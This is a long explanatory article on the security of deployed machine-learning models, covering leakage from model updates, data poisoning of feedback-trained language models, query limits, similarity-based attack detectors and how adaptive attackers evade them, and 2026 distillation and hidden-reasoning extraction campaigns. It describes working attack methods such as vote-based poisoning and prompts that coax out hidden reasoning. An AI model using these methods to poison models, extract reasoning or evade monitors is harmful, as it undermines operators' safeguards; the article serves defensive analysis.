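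Anyone who got scores for three queries before the update and three after it can work out the weights and b at both times and subtract. The weights changed by (0.23, 0.63) and b by 0.57. Dividing the weight changes by the change in b gives about (0.4, 1.1), which is the message the operator used for the update. Because b increased, the observer also knows that the operator labelled the message as spam. The update caused a negative flip as well, because the filter now blocks the harmless message (0, 1).

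This works so neatly because the model is tiny and the update contains a single message. For neural networks, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, trained another network to do the detective work:

1. The attacker sends the target 100 inputs and records the scores.
2. After the update, the attacker sends the same inputs again and subtracts the old scores from the new ones. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 differences.
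3. The attacker trains a model of the same design on similar data, then makes 10,000 updated copies of it, each with different new data, and records the differences for each copy.
4. The attacker trains a network to work back from the differences to the new data, and applies it to the target's differences.

When the update contained one new image, the attack identified the image's class 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68% of the time on handwritten digits. When it contained 100 new CIFAR-10 images, the attack identified the most common class among them 29% of the time. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time in each case.

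Salem and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the images themselves. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions were vague, such as a blurry aeroplane on a blue background, but the reconstructed digits often closely resembled the real ones.

The attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact design. In tests on records of visits to places in New York, using a smaller network as a stand-in for the target made the attacks less than 2% worse. Adding random noise to the scores made the attack on a single CIFAR-10 image 17% less accurate, but it didn't stop attackers from reconstructing larger updates.

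However, these updates contained at most 100 examples, all new. A commercial update may mix many thousands of new and old examples, which should make any one example harder to recover. The attack also needs the model's scores, and the researchers didn't test it with labels alone. These results are stronger evidence that updates leak some information than that attackers could reconstruct the data behind a typical update.

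The risk is easier to demonstrate for language models, which can memorise text word for word. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, 2019) found that comparing a model before and after an update revealed detailed information about changes in its training data.

This also applies when the operator removes data, for example because someone has asked for their records to be deleted. The safest way to do this seems to be retraining without the records. But Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that an attacker who also has the old version can use the new one to find what is missing. To guess the next word of a deleted passage, their attack scores each candidate by

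log p_new + g · (log p_old − log p_new),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two versions give the word, and g is a number above 1. Suppose the old version gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.4 and "Boston" 0.3, while the new version gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The old version alone would choose "Tuesday". With g = 2, the score is the logarithm of p_old²/p_new, which is 0.4 for "Tuesday" and 0.9 for "Boston". The attack chooses "Boston", because deleting the passage made that word less likely.

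Wu and colleagues gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it reproduced the second half exactly. On one set of texts, with the small language model Phi-1.5, the attack succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the old version alone and 0.4% for the new one. With the larger Llama2-7B the gain was smaller, from 38.4% for the old version alone to 43.8% for the attack.

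The attacker needs the old weights, or saved word probabilities from the old version. An operator can delete the old version from its own server, but it can't delete copies that users of a shipped model have kept. When users have kept copies, removing a record in an update may draw attention to that record.

How much an update leaks also depends on how the operator trains the new version. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that detects whether a text was in the private data used to further train a public model, by comparing the model before and after that training. With GPT-2 and a set of news articles, the attack detected 82.6% of the training texts when the extra training had adjusted all the weights, but only 1.5% when the training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number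 of additional ones.

### Teaching the model the wrong thing

Some operators train new versions on what their users send or report, which gives attackers a way to influence the model. Placing misleading examples in the training data is called data poisoning. Lohn describes how an attacker might poison an antivirus program that keeps learning. The attacker first distributes a harmless program that resembles their malware, then releases the malware once the antivirus has learned that such programs are safe.

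For the spam filter, this could take only ten examples. Suppose the filter takes a small training step, with η = 0.1, each time a user marks a message as "not spam". The spammer opens some accounts, sends them the original message, (1, 0.5), and marks it as "not spam" each time. The first report lowers the message's w·x + b from 1.5 to 1.32. After ten reports the value is just below zero, and the filter lets the unaltered message through to everyone. A real filter would also learn from users who reported the message as spam, so the spammer would have to outnumber those users or act before they received it.

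*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that learn from users' upvotes and downvotes. Users can vote on a response but can't write it, so the attacker first has to get the model to produce a false statement. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. The coin flip matters because upvotes train the model to give a response more often, and that training would have little effect if the model already gave the response every time.

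The researchers first tested how much damage such votes could do by putting poisoned examples directly into the feedback data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, a model with 7 billion weights chose the false answer to 97% of multiple-choice questions on the subject and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the problem. They report that an attacker with only prompts and votes could also plant false facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

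One user of a large service is unlikely to supply a tenth of its feedback. But Hillel and colleagues cite research that found the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a small share might still be enough. Their own training experiments used small models and simulated feedback, so it's unclear how many votes it would take to teach a commercial service's model something false.

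An operator can prevent further poisoning by freezing the model. But Lohn points out that continued updates can force attackers to change their evasion methods, and an attacker who has found a way past a frozen model has nothing new to overcome.

As a compromise, an operator can collect feedback continuously but train on it in batches, and test each new version before release. The tests can include inputs that earlier versions handled correctly, attacks on the new version, and questions on subjects where the feedback has changed suddenly. This process may catch negative flips and some poisoning, but it also keeps the old version in use longer.

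### How long the old version stays in use

The window of exposure includes the time the operator takes to notice an attack and to train, test and deliver a new version. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, distinguish proactive security, which increases the time and effort an attacker needs, from reactive security, which shortens the time before the operator notices and repairs the damage. They argue that proactive security can make reactive security harder. If a filter accepts only messages that look almost exactly like ordinary mail, spammers have to work harder to get past it, but the spam that gets through also looks like ordinary mail. The operator then has trouble finding that spam and training a new version to reject it.

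They suggest keeping some useful features out of the deployed model. Our spam filter's operator might record the age of each sender's account without using it to block anything. A spammer who had learned to get past the filter would have no reason to use older accounts, so a sudden rise in accepted mail from new accounts would alert the operator. The operator could then use account age in the next version.

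Testing a new version can be quick. In the study of Gemma's generations, each automated search for attacks took about four hours and used two graphics processors, one to run the model and one to judge its answers. Running three searches one after another would add about half a day per version. Training times vary too much between models to give a typical figure.

When a model runs on a server, all its users get the new version at once, but models on users' devices update at different times. Suppose half of the devices still running the old version update each week. The share still exposed after n weeks is then (1/2)ⁿ, or 6.25% after four weeks. With a million devices, an attacker would still have 62,500 targets at that point.

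Real updates can be much slower. Apple released iOS 18 in September 2024, and about 18 weeks later it reported that 68% of iPhones were running it. At a steady rate, half of the remaining phones would have updated every 11 weeks, rather than every week as in the illustration. This is a pessimistic guide to model updates, since some older iPhones couldn't run iOS 18 and many people put off installing a new operating system. An app that downloads its model separately, as Chrome does, can update much faster. The illustration's steady rate is also too simple, because some devices are rarely online and some never update.

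Releasing an update can make devices that haven't installed it easier to attack. An attacker who has both versions can search for malicious inputs that the new version blocks but the old one lets through. Those inputs will work on every device still running the old version.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act pushes manufacturers to update quickly. It covers most products with digital elements, including apps and connected devices, but not medical devices, which have their own rules. Only part of the Act applies as of December 2026, including a reporting duty that began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

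The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates, normally free of charge, for a support period that is usually at least five years. Where appropriate, products will have to install these updates automatically by default, though users will be able to postpone them or opt out.

It isn't clear how far these duties will apply to adversarial examples. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and its preamble mentions adversarial attacks and data poisoning in relation to high-risk AI systems. If a model that attackers can fool counts as vulnerable, a manufacturer that has wired the weights into silicon could struggle to comply unless it can fix the problem in the surrounding software. The act also requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from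 new features where technically feasible. This is difficult with a retrained model, because training that blocks an attack can also change the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

In the United States, medical device rules can slow updates down. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration again. For the most common type of application, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. A hospital could be using a model with a known weakness throughout that period.

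Congress created a faster way to update medical devices in December 2022, and it remains in force. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application to the FDA. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their risks.

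US law also requires manufacturers of new internet-connected medical devices to have a process for releasing security patches, and to release them as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities. The FDA doesn't usually require a new application for a change that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device. A retrained model will rarely qualify, because even if it blocks the attack, it may misread some scans that the old version read correctly. A manufacturer whose plan covers retraining on new scans could still release the model quickly if it passed the tests in the plan. If stopping the attack required a change that the plan didn't cover, such as using a second type of scan, the manufacturer would probably have to apply again.

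## How can a service answer its users while telling attackers less?

An operator whose model runs on a server can change the service around the model much faster than it can train and test a new version. The operator can return less information in each answer, limit how many queries each user can make, check who its users are, and refuse queries that look like part of an attack. All of these controls affect honest users too, sometimes more than they affect the attacker.

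### Fewer or noisier answers

Withholding confidence scores makes a service's model much harder to copy but does less to stop direct attacks. It also deprives honest users of the warning that a low score gives. For example, a bank that sends uncertain transactions to a human reviewer can't identify them from labels alone. Rounding the scores is a compromise, but attackers can often still work out the signs of the weights.

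The service could also add random noise to its scores. Suppose our spam filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score. When the spammer raised the first measurement by 0.1, the true score rose by 0.028. The noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07, so the spammer would see the score fall instead of rise about 35% of the time.

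The spammer can get around this by repeating queries. Averaging 25 scores at each of the two points cuts the noise to 0.014 and the chance of a wrong sign to about 2%, but it takes 50 queries. A bigger step takes fewer. Lowering the first measurement by a whole unit, from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5), lowers the true score from 0.82 to 0.38. That drop is six times the noise before averaging, so two queries are enough.

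If the filter acts on the noisy score, it will block a legitimate message with a true score of 0.45 about 16% of the time. Noise large enough to hide the spammer's bigger step would cause far more errors.

Random labels have the same drawback. If a service gives the wrong label 10% of the time, an attacker can ask three times and take the majority, which is wrong only 2.8% of the time. An honest user normally asks once, so they get the wrong label 10% of the time. The service can make repeated queries useless by always giving the same answer to the same input, but the attacker can then make tiny changes to the input and take the majority of those answers.

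A service always reveals some information to attackers. A mail provider doesn't have to tell senders whether it blocked their messages, but a spammer can open a mailbox with the same provider and see which messages arrive.

### Limits on queries and identity checks

A limit on queries usually applies to each account, so its strength depends on how hard it is to open another one. If an account costs an attacker *a* dollars and lasts for *n* queries, the limit adds *a/n* dollars to the price of each query. The table shows what this would mean for some of the attacks described earlier if an account cost $5 and lasted for 100 queries.

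| Attack | Queries | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling an image service, strongest recent attack | 20 per image | $1 per image |
| Copying a logistic regression from scores | 41 | $5 (one account) |
| HopSkipJump, small changes to one photograph | 15,000 | $750 |
| Copying a small neural network from labels | 108,200 | $5,410 |

The query limit would stop many people from copying the network, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to disguise one valuable image. It would also stop an honest researcher who wanted labels for 50,000 photographs, unless the service made an exception.

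Operators usually make exceptions for customers they have identified. Identity checks also make accounts harder for attackers to get, because each account requires a fake or borrowed identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts with the company. Those checks also apply to genuine students, independent researchers and new companies, who may find it harder than an established firm to prove who they are.

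An identity check also covers only the person who opens the account. If that person resells access, the operator doesn't know who is sending the queries.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

The queries in a direct attack tend to resemble each other. The spammer who looked for the filter's boundary sent four probes, each 0.1 away from (0.4, 0.8), and an attacker who runs HopSkipJump on a photograph sends thousands of slightly different versions of it. Stateful detection looks for groups of similar queries by comparing each query with earlier ones.

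The first defence of this kind against query attacks, from 2020, kept a separate history for each user. As Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, point out, this assumes that the operator can tell which queries come from the same person and that attackers rarely work together. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that avoids the problem by comparing queries by their content, whoever sent them. It works in three stages:

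1. The service computes a fingerprint of each query by rounding the input's numbers and hashing them.
2. It counts how much of the fingerprint matches the fingerprints of earlier queries.
3. If the match is too close, it treats the query as part of an attack. The operator can then refuse to answer or ban the account.

An ordinary hash of the whole picture would be useless here, because changing one pixel would change the hash completely. Rounding and hashing small pieces separately solves this. Take a picture of only eight pixels, with values from 0 to 255, and suppose the service divides each value by 50 and drops the remainder:

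| | Pixel values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 52, 118, 203, 87, 141, 166, 30, 95 | 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 |
| Altered query | 55, 113, 206, 90, 138, 170, 27, 101 | 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, 0, 2 |

The attacker has changed every pixel, but only the last one rounds to a different number. If the service hashes every run of three neighbouring numbers, it gets six hashes from each picture, and five of the six match. An unrelated picture would rarely share so many. The service can look up each hash in an index, which is much faster than comparing the new picture with every old one pixel by pixel.

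Larger changes leave fewer matches. If the attacker moves a value by t levels, the probability that it crosses a rounding boundary is about t/50, so the probability that a run of three stays the same is about (1 − t/50)³. This is 83% for a change of three levels but only 41% for a change of 13, which is roughly the tighter limit in the 2026 tests on commercial image services. Coarser rounding would preserve more matches between altered copies but also create more matches between unrelated pictures.

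*Blacklight* reports that its detector often caught attacks after a handful of queries, whereas the attacks would have needed several thousand to succeed. The paper also reports tests against idealised attackers who know the exact gradient at each query, which real attackers have to estimate. The detector caught 100% of the attacks that imitated CW and 81% of those that imitated PGD.

Honest users also send near-copies. A phone takes several pictures in a burst, a security camera sends almost the same frame all night, and a shop emails one newsletter to thousands of customers. An operator can raise the threshold for a match or exempt certain customers, but an attacker can exploit either change. Banning an account hinders an attacker more than refusing a single query does, but it also does more harm to a wrongly suspected user.

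### When the attacker learns the defence

An attacker can also learn from refusals. Suppose the spam filter refuses any message within 0.2 of an earlier one. The spammer's probes at a distance of 0.1 would fail, but the spammer could widen them until the refusals stopped. The filter's boundary is a straight line, so the wider probes would reveal its direction equally well. A network's boundary curves, so wider probes would give a poorer estimate of its direction, and the attacker would need more of them.

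A 2023 attack called OARS got past the Blacklight detector by adapting existing label-only attacks in response to the detector's refusals. Attackers can also rotate or shift a picture between queries, which often leaves the model's answer unchanged but makes the queries look less alike to a detector.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take this further by letting both the attacker and the defender learn. They treat an attack as a series of moves with adjustable settings. For HopSkipJump, these include how far the probes spread, how far each step goes, and any rotations and shifts. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, trying different settings and favouring those that bring better results, to find small changes that both fool the model and avoid detection. The defender uses the same method to adjust how the service responds. The researchers model the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one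 side's gain is the other's loss.

They conclude that a service needs active defences, which change how it responds to suspicious queries, because even a model trained to resist adversarial examples can't move its decision boundary while someone is probing it. But active defences aren't sufficient, because an attacker who adapts will eventually get past one with fixed settings. In experiments on image classification, the learning attackers got past Blacklight even without using its refusals as a signal. The researchers' own learning defence fully withstood OARS.

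This is good evidence against relying on fixed settings, but weaker evidence that a learning defence will last, because OARS is only one attack and the paper's argument implies that attackers would adapt to the new defence too. However, they would have to practise either on the live service, which uses up queries and accounts, or on a good imitation of the service and its defence.

An active defence can also give suspicious users misleading answers instead of refusing, so an attacker can't easily tell which queries triggered it. But an honest user whom the service has wrongly flagged can't easily tell either, whereas a refusal would at least let them complain or go elsewhere.

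### Why copying is harder to detect

Someone who wants to copy a model doesn't need to send similar queries. The spammer recovered the filter's weights with queries at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are far apart and could all be ordinary messages, so a detector that looks for near-copies would not flag them. To copy a larger model, an attacker can send real emails or photographs and divide them among many accounts.

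A ban also hurts a copier less than a direct attacker. If the operator bans a direct attacker halfway through, the attacker may have nothing usable. A copier keeps every answer collected before the ban and can continue from another account.

Attackers can make their queries look ordinary even more easily when the target is a language model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

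An honest company's app may put the same instructions in front of every customer's question, so repetition alone doesn't prove that someone is copying a model. Anthropic therefore also looked at the accounts and found that some had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. This requires far more information about customers than Blacklight's fingerprints do.

### The campaigns of 2026

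Anthropic published these findings in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of using distillation to copy Claude's abilities without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using software tools, coding, computer vision |
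| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using software tools |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account. Someone who asked Claude 20 questions a day would reach that in just over a month, so a limit low enough to stop the average account would also stop many ordinary users. But some accounts were used much more heavily. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each.

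Much of the access came through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but proxy services there offer it through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the law and national security site Just Security. An April White House memo, quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS, also described tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

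Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An update can interrupt an evasion attack by changing the model's mistakes, but a better model gives distillers more reason to copy it.

Other companies reported similar activity. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in one campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On September 8, three US agencies issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named the three companies from Anthropic's report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said that since at least late 2024 these six companies had extracted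 billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

The agencies recommended watching for unusual behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended that companies share information, since each sees only part of a campaign that uses several providers, and that they subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. But according to the same advisory, distillers check the quality of their data to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. A wrongly suspected customer who doesn't run such checks could keep using the altered answers.

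### Withholding the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this text and return just the answer or the answer with a summary of the reasoning. Like removing a classifier's scores, this limits what the service reveals. People who train other models on these models' outputs have tried to get around the limit.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation that had begun by the first week of July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

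OpenAI set out its defences on November 20 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes two of them. One scans the instructions that a model sends to outside software for any of its reasoning. The other addresses users who edit an earlier message and then ask the model to explain what it was thinking. When a user edits a message, OpenAI's system now drops the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

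Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted. This is an estimate of what real distillers obtained, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, whereas OpenAI's figure comes from attacks it staged itself.

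An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives more detail on Anthropic's methods:

- For two recent models, customers with API accounts created after August 31 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation.
- Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language.
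- Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Anthropic puts the classifier's false alarm rate below 0.1%. Even a rate this low can affect many honest users if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning and the classifier catches every attempt. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also block about ten honest requests for each real attempt. Tightening limits only after repeated alarms avoids penalizing most of these users, but a customer with an unusual legitimate task might trigger the classifier repeatedly and would pay for the blocked requests.

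Some developers also had to rewrite software that edited earlier messages. By turning distillers away, Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. The company acknowledges that distillers are paying customers, which gives providers a reason to do nothing. If only some providers act, distillers can move to the others.

O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise models that work on their own. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that a model has stopped following instructions. Customers who can't see it may not notice the problem until the model has done damage. A summary may be enough for some supervision, but it can leave out a detail that would have worried them.

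### How much a distiller can do without it

To test what hiding a model's reasoning achieves, Anthropic distilled its own Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, according to 许. A model trained on summaries was weaker but still capable, scoring 71.8%. O’Shei reports that OpenAI also found that exact reasoning worked better than summaries for training on coding and defensive security tasks.

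Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, went further and trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on a stronger model's actions with the reasoning left blank. In another version, they added short summaries of the reasoning. The table shows the small model's success on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B | 18% |
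| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B, with summaries | 35% |
| Visible outputs of GPT-5.6 Luna, with OpenAI's own summaries | 48% |

The last row shows that someone can copy useful abilities from a closed model using only what the provider returns. On SWE-bench Verified, the same training raised the small model's score from 3% to 28%. To stop this, a provider would have to withhold the summaries as well, and the visible actions would still be useful to the copier.

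### Does a distilled copy help to fool the original?

These results measure abilities, which matter most to a competitor. An attacker needs a copy that shares the original's mistakes. Like the rival spam filter, a distilled model could score well on software tests without sharing them.

Kopiczko and colleagues' method gives some reason to expect such differences. During training, they penalised the small model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and the trained model acted like the stronger one but reasoned in its own style. They measured the tasks it completed, but not how often the two models made the same mistakes or whether adversarial examples transferred between them. Anthropic's comparison of full reasoning and summaries likewise gives scores on a software test.

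Distillation could still help attackers. People who attack classifiers also train substitute models on the target's answers, and even a rough substitute is often good enough for finding inputs that fool the target. A distiller who chose queries near the target's mistakes, and trained the copy to repeat them, would probably get a better substitute than one who wanted a copy to help with coding.

The safety concern in Anthropic's reports is instead that distilled models may keep dangerous abilities but lose the safeguards around them. Someone could misuse such a model directly. But it would be poor practice for getting past Claude's safeguards, because a copy that rarely refuses anything wouldn't help an attacker learn which requests Claude would refuse. An attacker who alters pictures may not need to distil anything, since the VISTA attack fooled GPT-5, Gemini and Claude using models that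 anyone can download.

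## Which way of deploying a model suits which threat?

The best way to deploy a model depends on who would attack it and what they would gain. The table compares six deployment patterns. In one, vetted access tiers, the operator gives customers it has checked more than it gives the public, such as a higher query limit or confidence scores instead of labels. In another, an on-device filter with a server check, the device sends only suspicious cases to the operator, as Chrome's phishing filter does.

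| Pattern | Who holds the weights | Can the operator count queries? | How fast can it repair a fault? | What a successful attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server only | The operator | Yes, for each account | For everyone at once, when a new version is ready | Inputs that fool the model until the operator replaces it, and often afterwards |
| Server with vetted access tiers | The operator | Yes, and it knows who its heaviest users are | The same | The same, plus fuller answers if the attacker gets into a vetted account |
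| On-device filter with a server check | Users hold the filter's weights, and the operator holds the server's | Only for inputs that the filter sends on | At once on the server, gradually on devices | Inputs that the filter never sends to the server |
| Sealed on-device model | Users, in a form they can't read | Only if the seal holds and users can't reset the counter | Gradually, as devices update | Inputs that fool every device with that version, and the weights if the seal breaks |
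| Openly released weights | Anyone | No | Only for users who install the new version | Unlimited white-box practice, and a model to alter freely |
| Model fixed in hardware | Users, inside the chip | Usually not | By replacing the chip or changing the software around it | Inputs that may work for as long as the product is in use |

An operator can also combine patterns, as Google does with the public and private versions of its file classifier Magika.

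### Releasing the weights

An operator can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Each download is an exact copy that runs without contacting the operator, so deleting the original file doesn't affect it. A licence can forbid some uses, but it doesn't stop people who ignore it. The operator can publish a repaired version, but users have to choose to install it, and attackers can keep the old one to practise on.

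In return, anyone can test an open model without asking permission, and others can repeat the test on the same weights. Outsiders would find it much harder to run tests like those of Magika on a closed model.

Users of an open model can also decide when it changes. A hospital that has checked a model on its own scans can keep that version, whereas the operator of a server might replace it overnight with one that makes new mistakes. But a hospital that runs its own copy has to find and install fixes itself.

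Finally, users can keep their data on their own machines. A sealed on-device model can offer this too, but people can more easily verify that the data stays there when they can inspect the model and the software that runs it.

### What real attackers do

Losing secrecy matters most if attackers would use the weights. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that most attackers use much simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found none that stemmed from an adversarial example or involved gradients.

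They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers studied a smaller group closely and found that phishers had used tricks known for decades. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) used pages from this group in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, which describes blurry logos and added background patterns.

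A sample of pages the detector is uncertain about may miss the most skilled attackers. An attacker with access to the detector's gradients could alter a page until the detector confidently accepted it, which would keep the page out of the sample.

Simple methods can also be efficient. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners longer.

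Real systems also use other checks alongside the model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale automated activity, including attacks that rely on many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system combines results from several layers and doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a block. Outsiders normally can't query a network intrusion detector at all, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out.

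A recent attack on visual phishing detectors needs no gradients either. These detectors compare the logo in a screenshot of a web page with the logos of well-known companies. One of them, PhishIntention, takes the screenshot after two seconds, although web pages take 7.2 seconds to load on average. In *I can’t recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues made the logos on phishing pages appear gradually. When the screenshot showed only a quarter of the logo, PhishIntention and a similar detector, Phishpedia, caught none of the pages. Participants in a user study trusted 70% of the altered pages. Retraining the model wouldn't solve this, because the screenshot doesn't contain the information the model needs.

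However, in the 2024 studies, which involved 470 people, participants recognised real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Phishers therefore have some reason to replace crude tricks with subtler changes.

Some phishers may already tune their logos to evade detectors, but the evidence is weak. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,000 missed phishing pages for each of six detectors. For the four that relied on logos, visible differences such as a missing or recoloured logo accounted for 35% to 76% of the misses. On the other pages, the logo looked much like the real one. Many of these logos scored not far below the detection threshold, which Ji and colleagues consider a possible sign of deliberate tuning. However, every missed logo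 has to score below the threshold, and for Phishpedia the scores counted as close to it ranged widely, from 0.6 to 0.83.

Attackers can search systematically for inputs that fool the model without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues note that someone attacking Magika could try random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. The evidence that attackers avoid gradients therefore doesn't rule out attacks on the model.

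### When a robust model is worth its cost

A model trained to resist adversarial examples is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when the exchange is worthwhile. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, z the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs, and g the accuracy it gains on attacks. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice when

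p × (cost of a successful attack) × g > (1 − p) × (cost of an ordinary mistake) × z.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the condition becomes z < pA, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, pA is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust replacement has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

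Existing robust models can fall well short of that. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, compared two versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| On adversarial examples | 82.6% | 51.6% |

Here z is 10.5 points and g is 49.3 points. If a successful attack is as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the robust version is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 17.5% of inputs. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.

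Raff and colleagues recommend that operators recheck a random sample of the model's decisions, which would help them estimate p, the share of inputs that are attacks. If experts recheck 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the operator can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, provided the experts would recognise an attack. But p may rise, since a model that proves easy to fool will attract more attempts. The operator also has to pay for robust training, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

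Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet. They consider white-box evasion impractical against an average company, because someone with that much access could usually do harm in an easier way. They make exceptions for companies that have already suffered a data theft and for those that ship models to users, because users can reverse-engineer the models. The second exception would include makers of on-device malware and phishing filters.

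Attacks that fool one version of a model often fool the next, so the suggestion that retraining every quarter can stop old attacks from working looks optimistic.

### Attacks on deployed classifiers

Only one of the eight well-known cases that Raff and colleagues examined clearly involved criminals who fooled a deployed classifier for money. In 2018, two fraudsters in China began using photographs of other people and a deepfake app to pass the face check in a government tax system. They used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the fake video directly to the system. They set up a shell company, issued fake tax invoices and obtained $77 million. Eykholt and colleagues add that the app apparently let the fraudsters try as often as they liked.

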